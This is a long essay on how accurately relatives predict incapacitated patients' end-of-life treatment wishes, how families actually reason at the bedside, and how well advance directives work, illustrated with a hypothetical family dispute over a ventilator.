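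A year earlier, the same three researchers had reviewed 16 such studies in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). In these studies, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates considered 151 scenarios, more than 90% of which involved treatment needed to save or sustain life. Across 19,526 paired answers, surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time (confidence interval 63% to 72%). Their accuracy was 79% for scenarios involving the patient's current health and 58% for those involving dementia or stroke.

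Irene is therefore in the category that relatives predict least accurately. Claire and Martin expect opposite answers from their mother, so one of them must be wrong, but an average over thousands of other families cannot show which one.

In the 2006 review, surrogates whom patients had chosen predicted their choices correctly 69% of the time, compared with 68% for surrogates assigned by law. Surrogates who had talked with patients about their wishes were no more accurate than those who had not. Several studies found that doctors predicted patients' choices less accurately than relatives did.

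Patients expect surrogates to be more accurate than they are. *Substituted judgment* (1991) describes an early study in which chronically ill older patients considered whether they would want CPR in their current health and with worsening dementia. Of these patients, 87% thought their family would represent their wishes accurately, and 90% thought their doctor would. Actual agreement ranged from 59% to 88%. Only 16% had ever talked to a relative about resuscitation, and 7% to their doctor.

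### What a stranger would score

If 90% of people want a treatment, anyone who predicts "yes" for everybody will be right 90% of the time without having met any of them. This is the majority baseline. A surrogate's knowledge of the patient improves predictions only if the surrogate is right more often than that.

A stroke study by Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, includes enough data to work out the comparison. In the summer of 2011 they interviewed 200 patients in a Michigan emergency department, none of whom had come in with a stroke. Each patient picked a companion to act as surrogate, and the interviewer sent that person away before reading out four scenarios. In one, the patient chose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. In the other three, the alternatives to the drug were a procedure to remove the clot, a trial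 with fixed 50:50 odds of receiving an experimental treatment, and a trial that shifted the odds towards whichever treatment was doing better. The surrogate then heard the same scenarios.

| The drug, or… | Patients' most common choice | Surrogate accuracy | Majority baseline | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no treatment | Drug | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 |
| clot removal | Drug | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 |
| a trial with fixed odds | Drug | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 |
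| a trial with shifting odds | Trial | 49% | 58% | −0.02 |

In every row, always predicting the most common choice would have been more accurate than the surrogates the patients picked to speak for them. Averaged over the four questions, this baseline scored 81% and the surrogates 76.5%. The surrogates' 96% in the top row mostly reflects how many patients wanted the drug, rather than deep knowledge of each patient. Five of the 200 patients refused it, and only one of their surrogates predicted the refusal. Four other surrogates predicted a refusal from patients who wanted treatment.

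Those few cases matter to the courts because a judge asked to stop treatment needs to know how often relatives are right when they say the patient would refuse. That figure can be low even when overall accuracy is very high.

The last column corrects for chance in a slightly different way. Cohen's kappa compares the agreement between patients and surrogates with the agreement there would be if the surrogates had been shuffled at random among the patients:

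kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When the choice was between the drug and no treatment, 97.5% of patients said yes to the drug, and so did 97.5% of surrogates. If patients and surrogates were paired at random, both would say yes 95.06% of the time (0.975 × 0.975) and both would say no 0.06% of the time (0.025 × 0.025), so chance agreement is 95.1%. Observed agreement was 96%, which is 0.9 percentage points above chance out of a possible 4.9, giving a kappa of 0.18. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the 1991 study, no scenario had a kappa above 0.3.

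Bryant and colleagues think kappa understates how well their surrogates did. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, chance agreement is so high that a few mismatches pull kappa towards zero, an effect known as the kappa paradox. They prefer Gwet's AC1, a related statistic that estimates chance agreement differently and comes to 0.96, 0.87, 0.63 and −0.01 for the four questions. A hospital that wants to know how often patients would get the treatment they chose can be reassured by the 96% agreement and the matching AC1. Kappa is more useful for finding out whether surrogates know something about their particular patient, and on these questions there was little sign that they did.

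The surrogates did not notice how much less accurate they were on harder questions. On a scale from 0 to 10, their average certainty that the patient had made the same choice fell from 8.4 on the easiest question to 7.5 on the hardest, while their accuracy fell from 96% to 49%. They heard the scenarios in the same words as the patients and then rated how sure they were that the patient had chosen the same, so some may have said what they themselves would want instead of predicting the patient's choice.

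The Michigan baseline has an advantage no real predictor would have, because it is calculated from the answers it predicts. Older studies on life-sustaining treatment suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000), in *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices*, asked 401 outpatients aged 65 or over, and the surrogates they had named, about four treatments in each of nine illnesses. The surrogates predicted the patients' choices no better than a model that used the most common choice. Their accuracy did not depend on whether the pair had used an advance directive or discussed the choices. Houts, Smucker and colleagues (2002), in *Predicting Elderly Outpatients' Life-Sustaining Treatment Preferences over Time*, collected answers three times over two years. The model built on the first answers still beat the surrogates,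 as did an updated version.

Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule based on national polls and similar research, without using data from the patients in the studies. It predicted that a person would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. Many scenarios gave no figures, so the rule also predicted a "yes" when the prognosis was described in hopeful terms and a "no" when it was described in gloomy terms. The rule was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for surrogates on the same scenarios.

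Both figures are ten points above the 68% of the 2006 review because the comparison could use only some of the scenarios, and those were the easier ones, involving familiar conditions such as coma. The average accuracy of surrogates therefore depends heavily on which scenarios researchers choose. Similar families will score higher in a study whose scenarios most people agree on than in one whose scenarios divide people.

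### Newer studies

Research since 2020 has found broadly similar accuracy. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 34 articles about families preparing for dementia. Among the studies that reported surrogates' accuracy as a percentage, the median was 71%, and the middle half lay between 64% and 75%. The lowest and highest figures, 33% and 100%, come from a single study of 14 pairs. All eight surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who had only a verbal description. This is weak evidence for a large effect, because only eight people watched the video and the choice was among three broad kinds of care, but it suggests that some surrogates predict wrongly because they cannot picture the illness.

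Clayton and colleagues also list several studies in which surrogates who had talked with the patient were more accurate, contrary to the 2006 review. In most of these studies, the researchers did not decide who talked. Families who discuss death probably differ from other families in other ways, which may explain some of the difference in accuracy.

*I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) used a survey of 667 people over 50 in Switzerland whose partners had answered the same questions. One question, close to Irene's situation, asked whether they would forgo all life-prolonging measures if an accident, stroke or heart attack had left them unable to decide and doctors thought they were unlikely to regain that ability. Respondents predicted their partner's answer correctly 81.3% of the time. But 94.6% of the people surveyed would forgo treatment, so a stranger who predicted that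 for everyone would have been right about 95% of the time. People were more divided on whether they would want CPR in their current health, with 63.3% in favour, and 27.3% of respondents got their partner's wish wrong.

More than 80% of the Swiss respondents believed they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Those who said "very well" about medical treatment averaged about half a correct answer more, out of three questions, than those who said they knew little. The couples may have helped each other with the questionnaire, in which case they know somewhat less about each other's wishes than their scores indicate.

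The Swiss survey also shows how much measured accuracy depends on scoring. For 11 more general wishes, such as choosing where to die or not being a burden, respondents guessed how important each was to their partner on a four-point scale. They matched the exact answer on an average of 5.1 items, or 46%. Counting "important" and "very important" as one answer, and the two lower ratings as another, raises the average to 8.6 items, or 78%. Two studies can therefore report different accuracy because they offered different numbers of possible answers, even if the families knew the patients' wishes equally well.

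*End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients* (Hara, Ajitomi and colleagues, August 2026) reported on 218 patients and the 324 relatives and friends they had named to speak for them. Patients chose which of 14 things mattered to them, and the relatives and friends predicted their choices. Independence in daily life mattered to 88% of patients, but only 65% of the relatives and friends expected it to. They also overestimated the importance of long life, which 37% of patients chose and 52% of the relatives and friends thought they would. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.03 to 0.32 across the 14 items.

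Relatives also differed sharply from patients on the questionnaire's six other items about treatment. But they answered those items by saying what care they themselves would want the patient to have, so the mismatch shows disagreement within families and does not measure surrogate accuracy.

Spalding, in *Why Are They Wrong?*, looked for traits that make a good surrogate. The study recruited 154 people over 45 online during the Covid-19 pandemic, and each passed a second survey to the adult likely to decide for them. The surrogates generally predicted poorly. Those with more empathy, stronger religious feeling or more trust in the medical profession did slightly better. But all the factors linked to accuracy together explained only 12% of the variation in it, and none made a clear difference once the others were taken into account, so a hospital could not use them to tell which of two relatives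 would predict better.

### Surrogates who say they don't know

Many surveys let surrogates answer that they are unsure, so researchers must decide how to score that answer. Johansson and Broström (2008), in *Turning failures into successes*, found that a significant number of studies recorded it as a prediction that the patient would accept treatment. Researchers who did this reasoned that doctors normally treat unless someone refuses, so an unsure surrogate leads to treatment.

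Johansson and Broström call this a confusion. The clinical default determines what will happen to the patient. A surrogate who says "I don't know" has made no prediction, so her answer can't be counted as correct.

Enough surrogates are unsure that the way researchers score them affects the measured accuracy. Clayton and colleagues cite an American study of 2,750 pairs in which surrogates were wrong in 12% to 22% of cases and unsure in another 11% to 16%. Suppose that in an invented set of 100 pairs, 70 surrogates predict correctly, 15 predict wrongly and 15 are unsure. If researchers count the unsure surrogates as not having known, accuracy is 70%. If they drop them, it is 70 out of 85, or 82%. If they score them as "yes" and ten of those 15 patients want treatment, accuracy is 80%. In a scenario about permanent coma, where perhaps three of the 15 would want treatment, scoring the unsure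 as "yes" gives 73% and counts 12 wrong predictions that the surrogates never made.

So the practice can make surrogates look more accurate than they are or too eager for treatment, depending on what most patients want. It also hides which surrogates know they are unsure. A daughter who knows this can ask her aunt, or tell the doctors to rely on something else. In the Swiss survey, where "I have no idea" was a separate answer, about 10% of respondents chose it when asked about life-prolonging treatment. Among those who did make a prediction, about 91% were right, which is still below the baseline.

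### Patients who change their answers

All these studies treat what the patient said on the day as the correct answer. Asked again later, many patients say something else.

In *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (2014), Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues found 24 studies with enough data to measure how stable patients' preferences were over time. In 17 of them, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it, and seriously ill people's preferences were more stable than those of older people without a serious illness.

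Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from 25 later studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. The results differ partly because they counted anyone who changed at least once, and used the highest figure when a study gave several, so a patient who wavered in one interview out of seven counted as unstable. In the better studies, each extra interview was associated with about seven more patients in every hundred changing their answer. In one study outside the review, researchers asked terminally ill people about their will to live every 12 hours and found that it rose and fell with their health and mood.

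Patients' wishes about extending their lives matter most to a surrogate, but they may be among the least settled. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. At least 80% gave stable ratings to each of five preferences, such as staying comfortable or independent, but only 61% were consistent about how important it was to extend their lives.

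If a patient's answers vary, even someone who knew her perfectly would sometimes predict them wrongly. Suppose a patient has a settled view on a yes-or-no question and gives it with probability *q* each time she is asked, independently of her earlier answers. Her answers in two interviews will then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². If patients repeat their own answers 80% of the time, *q* is about 0.89, so a surrogate or algorithm that predicts their settled views could match at most about 89% of the answers they give on a particular day.

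The same model can be used to adjust a surrogate's score. If she knows the patient's settled view with probability *a*, she matches the patient's answer on the day with probability *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*). An observed accuracy of 68% then implies that *a* is about 73%, so patients' inconsistency would account for roughly five of the 32 percentage points of error, and surrogates' mistakes for the rest. The adjustment raises the majority baseline in the same way, so a surrogate who scores below the baseline remains below it.

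A cruder method is to divide the surrogate's accuracy by the patient's agreement with herself, which here gives 68/80, or 85%. This is a reasonable way to compare the surrogate with the patient's own earlier answer, but it is not a share of the best possible score, because a surrogate who always knew the patient's settled view would get 89/80, or 111%.

Neither adjustment accounts for patients who really change their minds. The model assumes a fixed view and some noise, but a person who learns that her cancer has spread may have good reason to want something different. Houts and colleagues saw a slow drift of this kind over two years. By the end, four of the 27 majority choices in their model no longer qualified and five new ones did, and every change was towards refusing treatment. A surrogate who predicted a patient's choices accurately in the first year could therefore get them wrong in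 the third because she had not kept up with the patient's views.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a 2026 paper, rightly argues that changes of mind limit how well any person or machine can predict the wishes of a patient who can no longer speak. But it overstates the evidence when it claims that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. A surrogate who is right 68% of the time on questions with two answers clearly does better than chance. Surrogates have mostly failed, however, to do better than a rule that predicts each patient wants what most people want.

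### From the questionnaire to the bedside

Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that 68% overstates surrogates' accuracy in hospitals, because real surrogates are frightened, grieving and trying to follow difficult medical facts. There are also reasons to expect real surrogates to do better than those in surveys. A relative filling in a survey has a few lines of text and no one to ask, while Claire and Martin have had six days with their mother's doctors, know her actual prognosis, and can compare their memories of her. Since nobody can ask Irene, neither guess can be checked.

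*When Life Imitates Art* (2014) likens these studies to the *Newlywed Game*, an American television quiz in which couples guessed each other's answers, and argues that counting how often surrogates "get it right" has distracted researchers from how surrogates make decisions. This is a fair criticism of the research agenda, but the counts are still relevant, because the law instructs surrogates to decide as the patient would have, and their success at doing so is one reason people give for trusting them.

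Researchers disagree about what these results should change. The 1991 study concluded that a strict standard of substituted judgment was of doubtful use. Johansson and Broström (2014), in *Empirical Fallacies in the Debate on Substituted Judgment*, answer three objections based on empirical research and hold that none is a reason to abandon the standard. A rule can be right even if the people who apply it make many mistakes, and relatives may be no better at judging a patient's best interests than at predicting her choices. The 2006 review concluded more narrowly that accuracy cannot justify relying on relatives. On that view, the patient's wishes remain the goal, but her family may not be the best source of information about them.

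## How families reason when they decide for a relative

Accuracy studies score relatives as if they were trying to guess the patient's answer. *When Life Imitates Art* questions whether relatives do this, whether patients want them to, and whether relatives are as disinterested as the studies assume. Researchers who have interviewed surrogates or watched them at the bedside find that they are often trying to do something else.

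### What surrogates say guided them

Devnani, Slaven and colleagues (2017), in *How Surrogates Decide*, surveyed 362 surrogates of patients aged 65 or over at three hospitals in Indiana. Each had recently made a real decision about life-prolonging treatment, a medical procedure, or where the patient should go after leaving hospital. The surrogates rated 16 principles for importance, then picked the one that had mattered most.

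| Principle | Picked as most important | Rated extremely important |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's pain and suffering | 21% | 67% |
| Improving the patient's health | 19% | 66% |
| The patient's best interests | 19% | 66% |
| Trying everything possible to save the patient | 14% | 46% |
| What the patient would have wanted, based on past wishes | 12% | 55% |

The researchers expected most surrogates to put the patient's preferences first. Only 21% did, while 78% put some aspect of the patient's well-being first. Under the usual order of standards, well-being comes first only when nobody knows enough about the patient's wishes. But two-thirds of the surrogates who put well-being first had talked with the patient about health care, so not knowing the patient's wishes cannot fully explain their choice.

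The two categories overlap, however. A daughter may pick "pain and suffering" because her mother always dreaded pain. "Trying everything possible" counts as well-being in the survey, though it could equally express what the patient or the daughter wanted. The surrogates were also describing their own reasoning, and the survey could not show whether they had actually decided that way.

Hardly any of them picked their own wishes, their own faith, the family's agreement or the cost of care as the most important principle. Surrogates mention these motives more readily in interviews. IU School of Medicine (2013) describes a study by Fritsch and colleagues in which surrogates imagined what they would want and considered their own needs as well as the patient's. Alexia Torke, the study's senior researcher, is one of the physicians who wanted to replace substituted judgment. In Medical Xpress (2013)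 she compares the surrogates' reasoning to the Golden Rule. She adds that surrogates are survivors who have to live with the rest of the family afterwards.

Although no legal standard requires Claire and Martin to protect their relationship with each other when they decide about their mother, Irene, it probably matters to them. It might well have mattered to her too.

Surrogates also form their own view of the patient's chances. *End-of-Life Care Decision-Making in Stroke*, a review, reports that few surrogates of critically ill patients rely only on what the doctors tell them. Many also consider how the patient looks, their own faith, and their sense of the patient's will to live. So Claire and Martin could agree about what their mother would accept and still disagree about the ventilator, because Martin thinks she looks stronger than she did on Monday.

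### At the bedside

Surveys and interviews capture only what people remember and are willing to admit. The sociologist Susan Shapiro and a medical social worker instead spent more than two years in two intensive care units of an Illinois teaching hospital, where they observed over 1,000 conversations about 205 patients who could not decide for themselves. They made no recordings and took notes only after each conversation, so the quotations are reconstructions.

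The patient's wishes came up less often than the law might lead one to expect. In *Advance Directives*, Shapiro (2012) reports that in 35% to 43% of cases, depending on the count used, someone described wishes the patient had expressed. When the subject came up, relatives raised it themselves almost three-quarters of the time. Other families may have acted on wishes they never mentioned to the staff. The figures also leave out the many inferences families drew from the patient's personality or from choices the patient had once made for someone else.

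Families reasoned in widely different ways, according to chapter one of Shapiro's 2019 book, which is reprinted with a summary in the American Bar Foundation's *ABF Scholar Sheds a Light on Life-and-Death Decisions in Intensive Care* (2019). Some relatives repeated the patient's instructions, which could be decades old. Some tried to decide as the patient would have, and some tried to do whatever was best for the patient. Others put off the decision in the hope that the patient would recover enough to make it, or left the outcome to God. A few followed their own wishes. Some avoided deciding because they did not accept the diagnosis or did not trust the doctors. Many families moved from one approach to another as the days went by.

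When asked what the patient would want, one man's partner said, "He didn't want all this. I'm keeping him alive for me." This is a kind of love, but Toomey bases the surrogate's authority on a different kind, in which the surrogate cares that the patient's life goes as the patient wants. Cases like this partner's were rare. Far more of the surrogates who disagreed with the patient's wishes accepted that they had to follow them anyway.

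Even a family determined to follow a patient's wishes may have to choose between conflicting ones. A 76-year-old man had signed a document refusing a breathing tube and naming his wife as his agent. At 3.25 one morning, alone and struggling to breathe, he agreed to the tube. His wife, daughter, daughter-in-law and two sons were furious, and all said that this was not what he wanted. His wife and daughter-in-law thought he had been frightened, and the daughter-in-law had discussed his wishes with him at length in the previous three months. After consulting the head of the ethics committee, the doctors removed life support later that morning, and he died around midnight.

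The family may well have been right. But they overrode his last choice because they thought fear had distorted it, and a patient who really had changed his mind would have looked much the same to them. Researchers testing the accuracy of the family's prediction would have scored it as correct if they had asked him what he wanted a month earlier, but as wrong if they had asked him at 3.25 a.m.

Relatives can also influence the wishes they later report. The parents of a young man with cancer insisted on every attempt to restart his heart because he had told his oncologist, in front of his mother, that he wanted everything done. His mother said she wished they could take him off the machines. He died after four rounds of resuscitation. Earlier hospital notes suggest he had wanted aggressive treatment only if his prognosis was good, and had been afraid of letting his parents down by saying so.

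### Predicting from oneself

Surrogates who do try to predict the patient's choice tend to start from what they would choose themselves. Psychologists call this projection. To detect it, a researcher must ask each patient what they want, and each surrogate both what they predict the patient wants and what they would want for themselves. Most accuracy studies compare only the patient's wishes with the surrogate's prediction.

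Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in romantic relationships to make imaginary end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. Participants predicted that their partners would choose much as they would themselves. These predictions weren't necessarily wrong, since couples often think alike. The review *Toward a Psychology of Surrogate Decision Making* leaves open how far people deciding for others predict what the other person wants, and how far they apply a distorted version of their own way of deciding.

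An accuracy score may not show whether relatives are projecting their own preferences or using what they know of the patient. Suppose 100 mothers say whether they would want a ventilator after a severe stroke, and one child of each predicts the answer. In 70 families, mother and child would make the same choice for themselves, and in the other 30 they would not. If every child projects, the predictions are right in the 70 families and wrong in the 30. If every child instead ignores their own preferences and uses what they know of their mother, and is right 70% of the time in both kinds of family, the overall accuracy is also 70%.

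| How the child predicts | Correct in the 70 families that agree | Correct in the 30 that differ | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the child's own choice | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| From knowledge of the mother | 49 | 21 | 70 |

Both methods score 70%. But a child who projects assumes that the mother wants what the child would want, which is wrong for every mother whose wishes differ from her child's. Those mothers most need a surrogate who can tell their wishes from the surrogate's own.

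Projection is still a sensible fallback for someone who knows little. Relatives often share a religion, an upbringing and a social class, so a daughter's own answer is some evidence of her mother's, and usually better evidence than a stranger's. Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, point out that surrogates' predictions may rest on this shared background instead of on knowledge of the particular patient. They tested whether relatives do better at predicting a person's life story, which is broader than a treatment choice. The study included 90 pairs of spouses, siblings, or parents and children, and measured life story by a ranking of 47 statements about the end of life. Relatives' predictions of the ranking were also inadequate, which counts against the proposal that surrogates should rely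 on the patient's life story because her treatment choices are too hard to guess.

A surrogate could reach the 68% average accuracy in the 2006 review while knowing very little about the patient's wishes. Suppose a surrogate's own choice would match the patient's 60% of the time. If the surrogate knows the patient's wish in one case out of five and otherwise assumes it matches their own, they will be right in 20% + (80% × 60%) = 68% of cases. Real surrogates may not reason like this, but we can't rule it out from the average alone.

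Before they argue any further about the remark in the car, Claire and Martin could each say what they would want for themselves in Irene's place. If Claire would refuse the ventilator and Martin would accept it, their disagreement about their mother may partly reflect their own different preferences. If Claire would accept it for herself but still thinks her mother would refuse, projection cannot explain her prediction, and Martin has more reason to take it seriously.

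### What deciding costs the surrogate

*Systematic Review* (Wendler and Rid, 2011) covers 40 studies, with 2,854 surrogates, of how deciding for a patient affects the person who decides. In the 11 studies that measured the effects in numbers, at least a third of surrogates suffered emotionally from the decision. The other 29, which used interviews or similar methods, reported that many or most did. The harm was often substantial and typically lasted months, and sometimes years. Surrogates most often described stress, guilt, and doubt about whether they had chosen correctly. Nine studies also found a few surrogates who had benefited, for instance by feeling satisfied that they had supported the patient.

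These surrogates were often also grieving, and the studies could not always separate the effect of deciding from the effect of losing someone. In nine of the studies, fewer than half of the people approached took part, so the figure of a third could be too high if the most distressed people were more willing to take part, or too low if they were less willing.

Knowing what the patient wanted often made the decision easier to live with. In *Reconceptualizing the Experience of Surrogate Decision Making*, Braun, Naik and McCullough (2009) think this is because a surrogate who is sure of the patient's wishes does not feel that she is deciding. In one of their examples, a man with motor neurone disease had refused a ventilator many times. When he became delirious, his wife told the doctor what he had always said, and felt that she was carrying out his wishes. In the other, a husband had never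 discussed medical care with his wife. After ten days on a ventilator she had not improved, and he had to choose between a surgical airway and comfort care. He asked the doctors to do everything while he came to terms with losing her.

Braun and colleagues suggest that doctors should, at least at first, hear a request to "do everything" as a request for help. The husband may have been putting off a choice he could not bear to make, rather than predicting what his wife would want or judging her interests. If so, a doctor could ease some of his burden by recommending a course of action, much as Sulmasy advises.

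The Indiana survey gives less support to the idea that following the patient's wishes protects the surrogate. Surrogates who put the patient's preferences first were no less anxious, depressed or torn about the decision than those who put well-being first. The findings are compatible, because a surrogate can give her mother's wishes priority without being sure what they were. Claire is in that position, and her brother adds to the strain because he remembers their mother differently.

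### What patients ask of their surrogates

Patients might want surrogates to predict their choices, even if families find it hard. In *Surrogate Decision Making*, Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014) studied which procedures people prefer and how accurate those procedures are. They asked 618 mostly young people online and 50 retirement home residents to imagine being either an incapacitated patient or a patient's relative, and to rank six ways of making the decision.

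In both groups and both roles, people's first choice was a surrogate the patient had named. A family discussion leading to consensus came second and a family vote third. The doctor, the relative chosen by law and a statistical rule based on what similar patients want ranked lowest, with the statistical rule last. Among the older participants, the middle rankings were too close to separate.

In a second study, Frey and colleagues recruited 64 Swiss families and picked one member of each at random to play the patient. The "patients" answered 24 questions about treating complications such as pneumonia in people with conditions such as coma and dementia. Their relatives each predicted the answers alone, then discussed their predictions and agreed on a joint one. Some families argued for up to an hour and a half.

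The named surrogates were right 68% of the time, the relatives the law would have chosen 70%, family discussions 71%, and votes 72%. A family member picked at random would have been right 67% of the time. The differences are too small to matter. On the eight questions that divided patients most evenly, only the discussions and the votes did better than chance.

Most of the methods were also biased towards predicting that the patient wanted treatment. The votes avoided this partly because the researchers counted a tie as a refusal. Had they counted ties as acceptance, the votes would have favoured treatment in 81% of cases, when patients wanted it in only 53%, and accuracy would have fallen to 64%. Claire and Martin are tied, so Frey's rule would stop Irene's ventilator. That is a serious decision to base on a tie-break that researchers chose to correct an average bias in imaginary cases.

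People prefer to choose their own surrogate, even though that person predicts their wishes no more accurately than the relative the law would pick. They may care who decides as well as what is decided, or they may expect the person they choose to be right more often. The second explanation is possible, because patients tend to overrate their relatives' accuracy. If it is correct, patients want an accurate prediction but are mistaken about who can provide one.

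At the time of Shapiro's study, the Illinois power of attorney for health care included three optional statements about treatment. Patients could tick one to ask for their lives to be prolonged as far as possible, or another to ask for this unless they were in an irreversible coma. They could tick a third to let their agent decide whether the burdens of treatment outweighed its benefits, taking into account suffering, expense and quality of life. Of the 33 patients in her study whose forms were on file and who had ticked a statement, 26 had ticked the third.

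That statement calls for the agent's own judgment and doesn't mention guessing what the patient would have said. The sample is tiny, though, and some of the 26 may have been following the advice of the many ethicists who recommend that option. The other seven gave their agents less freedom, asking for their lives to be prolonged, three in any circumstances and four unless they were in an irreversible coma. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, a study of attitudes to algorithms that predict patients' choices, found that patients and surrogates disagree about whose preferences should determine how the decision is made. This is in tension with the close agreement that Frey and colleagues found between people imagining the two roles.

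This evidence suggests that many patients want their surrogates to do more than predict what they would choose. They pick someone they trust and often leave her room to use her judgment in circumstances that neither of them could foresee. She must still use it for the patient's sake, so the partner who kept a man alive for the partner's own sake failed as a surrogate, however the role is defined. But a surrogate who knew that her mother wanted her to do what seemed best would be following her mother's wishes by doing that, even if her mother would have chosen differently.

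So it matters what Irene meant when she laughed and said the children would sort it out. She may just have wanted to change the subject, or she may have been telling her doctor that she trusted them to decide together. If she meant that she trusted them, Claire and Martin have more freedom than either of them thinks, and less need to prove what she would have said about a ventilator.

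## Advance directives and care planning: what writing wishes down achieves

If Irene had filled in and signed an advance directive when her family doctor brought it up, Claire and Martin would have had more to go on than a few remarks. For decades American courts, legislatures and medical associations have urged people to write advance directives, usually living wills, which list the treatments a person would want or refuse if she could no longer decide.

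In 1990, the year of the *Cruzan* ruling, Congress passed the Patient Self-Determination Act, which requires hospitals and other medical institutions to tell patients about the advance directives their state allows. Its supporters expected that patients who wrote down their wishes would get the treatment they wanted.

### What has to go right

In *Enough*, Fagerlin and Schneider (2004) set out five conditions for a living will to work. People must have one, know what they will want, and be able to put it into words. The document must then reach the people making the decision, who must understand and follow it. Fagerlin and Schneider concluded that living wills meet none of these conditions and mostly never could.

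By one estimate, roughly 18% of Americans have a living will. In one study, every dialysis patient thought living wills were a good idea, but only 35% had one. Many people would rather leave the decision to others, so ignorance does not seem to be the main reason they don't write one. In two large hospital studies, 71% and 78% of patients preferred that their family and doctor make the final decision about resuscitation.

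The 18% is misleading, though, because most adults are far from needing a directive. *Advance directives and outcomes of surrogate decision making before death* (2010) used survey interviews about 3,746 people who had died at 60 or older. Of these, 42.5% had needed a decision about treatment, and 70.3% of that group could not make it themselves. So about 30% of everyone in the study needed someone else to decide. Of that 30%, 67.6% had a directive, though some of those directives may only have named a surrogate.

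The second condition is harder to meet. One study followed 18 women from a natural childbirth class. Their views on pain and anaesthesia were fairly stable before labour. Once active labour began, they cared more about avoiding pain, and after the birth they again leaned towards doing without anaesthesia next time. In another study, 201 older people considered the same treatment described in three ways. When the description was negative, 12% accepted the treatment, compared with 18% when it used the wording of a directive already in use and 30% when it was positive. More than three-quarters changed their minds at least once when only the description changed.

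Schneider asked people what was in their own living wills. The most common answer was "It says I don't want to be a vegetable." The earliest forms were about as vague. Reformers replaced them with detailed questionnaires, which asked about more situations than most people could understand. They then tried the "values history", a long account of the patient's beliefs from which others could infer specific answers. The surrogate has to work out whether a general statement applies to the patient's situation, and specific instructions often address a different one.

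Many directives then fail to reach the hospital or its charts. In one study of 182 patients who had completed a living will before admission, only 26% of their hospital charts recorded it accurately, and 16% contained the form. In another study, 35% of nursing home residents who had a directive arrived at hospital with it.

Even when staff have the document, they may not think it applies yet. Joan Teno and colleagues found that neither doctors nor families thought it was time to use a directive until the patient seemed "absolutely, hopelessly ill", and by then treatment looked pointless anyway. They found no sign that doctors were simply ignoring directives. It is hard to recognise when a patient is that ill. On the day before death, the typical patient with heart failure still has an estimated 50% chance of living another six months. Irene's case shows the same difficulty, because a living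 will usually takes effect when a patient is terminally ill, and her doctors expect her to survive.

Suppose that 68% of the patients who need a directive have one, 71% of wishes about life-sustaining treatment stay the same, 26% of charts record the directive, and doctors follow three-quarters of the directives they have. Multiplying these rates gives about 9%. This is only a rough guide, because the figures come from different groups of patients and partly overlap, but it suggests that the largest loss comes from directives missing from charts. If every directive reached the chart, the result would be 36%. Fagerlin and Schneider agree that this problem is the easiest of the five to fix, though they think the cost would be too high.

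### What the experiments found

*Enough* draws on many small studies of separate steps. Other researchers have tested whole programmes by randomly assigning patients, or their doctors and hospitals, to receive either help with planning or usual care.

The largest early attempt was SUPPORT, which Connors, Dawson and colleagues (1995) reported in *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients*. The researchers first observed 4,301 patients with life-threatening illnesses at five American teaching hospitals. Only 47% of doctors knew when their patients wanted to avoid CPR, and doctors wrote 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders within two days of death. For the next 4,804 patients, the researchers randomly assigned groups of doctors to get help or not. Those who got help received estimates of each patient's chance of survival and likely disability, and a trained nurse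 talked repeatedly with the patient, family and staff to draw out preferences and encourage planning.

The SUPPORT intervention made almost no difference. In the group with the nurse, 40% of patients discussed CPR with their doctor, compared with 37% in the other group. Patients in both groups spent as long in intensive care, on ventilators or in a coma before death, and doctors wrote no more do-not-resuscitate orders and wrote them no earlier. A later analysis, *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, examined 11 possible explanations. One was that staff too readily ignored the nurses. Another was that the project was wrong to expect better individual decisions to change how hospitals treat dying patients.

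While SUPPORT tested whether planning changes what hospitals do, Ditto and colleagues (2001), in *Advance directives as acts of communication*, tested whether a directive helps a surrogate know what the patient wants. They randomly assigned 401 pairs of older outpatients and their chosen surrogates to five groups. These were apparently the same pairs that Smucker and colleagues studied. In one group, surrogates predicted the patient's choices without any help. In the other four, surrogates first read a directive the patient had written, based either on medical scenarios or on general values, with or without discussing it with the patient. None of the four methods significantly improved predictions for any illness or treatment.

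If the patient had never written a directive before, discussing one did make both patient and surrogate more comfortable and more confident that the surrogate understood the patient's wishes. Fagerlin and Schneider call this ironic, because a tool meant to protect autonomy mainly gives people false confidence. That seems too harsh, given how many surrogates later suffer from doubt about their decisions. But Claire could have read her mother's living will and felt surer of her answer without being any more likely to be right.

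A directive may help strangers more than people who know the patient. Fagerlin and Schneider cite a study in which emergency doctors who had never met the patients predicted their wishes more accurately after reading their living wills. Family doctors in a similar study did not improve. A spouse of 40 years may already know roughly what a form can convey, but an emergency doctor does not. If so, directives would help most when no relative is available, as with the patients Farrell and colleagues call unbefriended.

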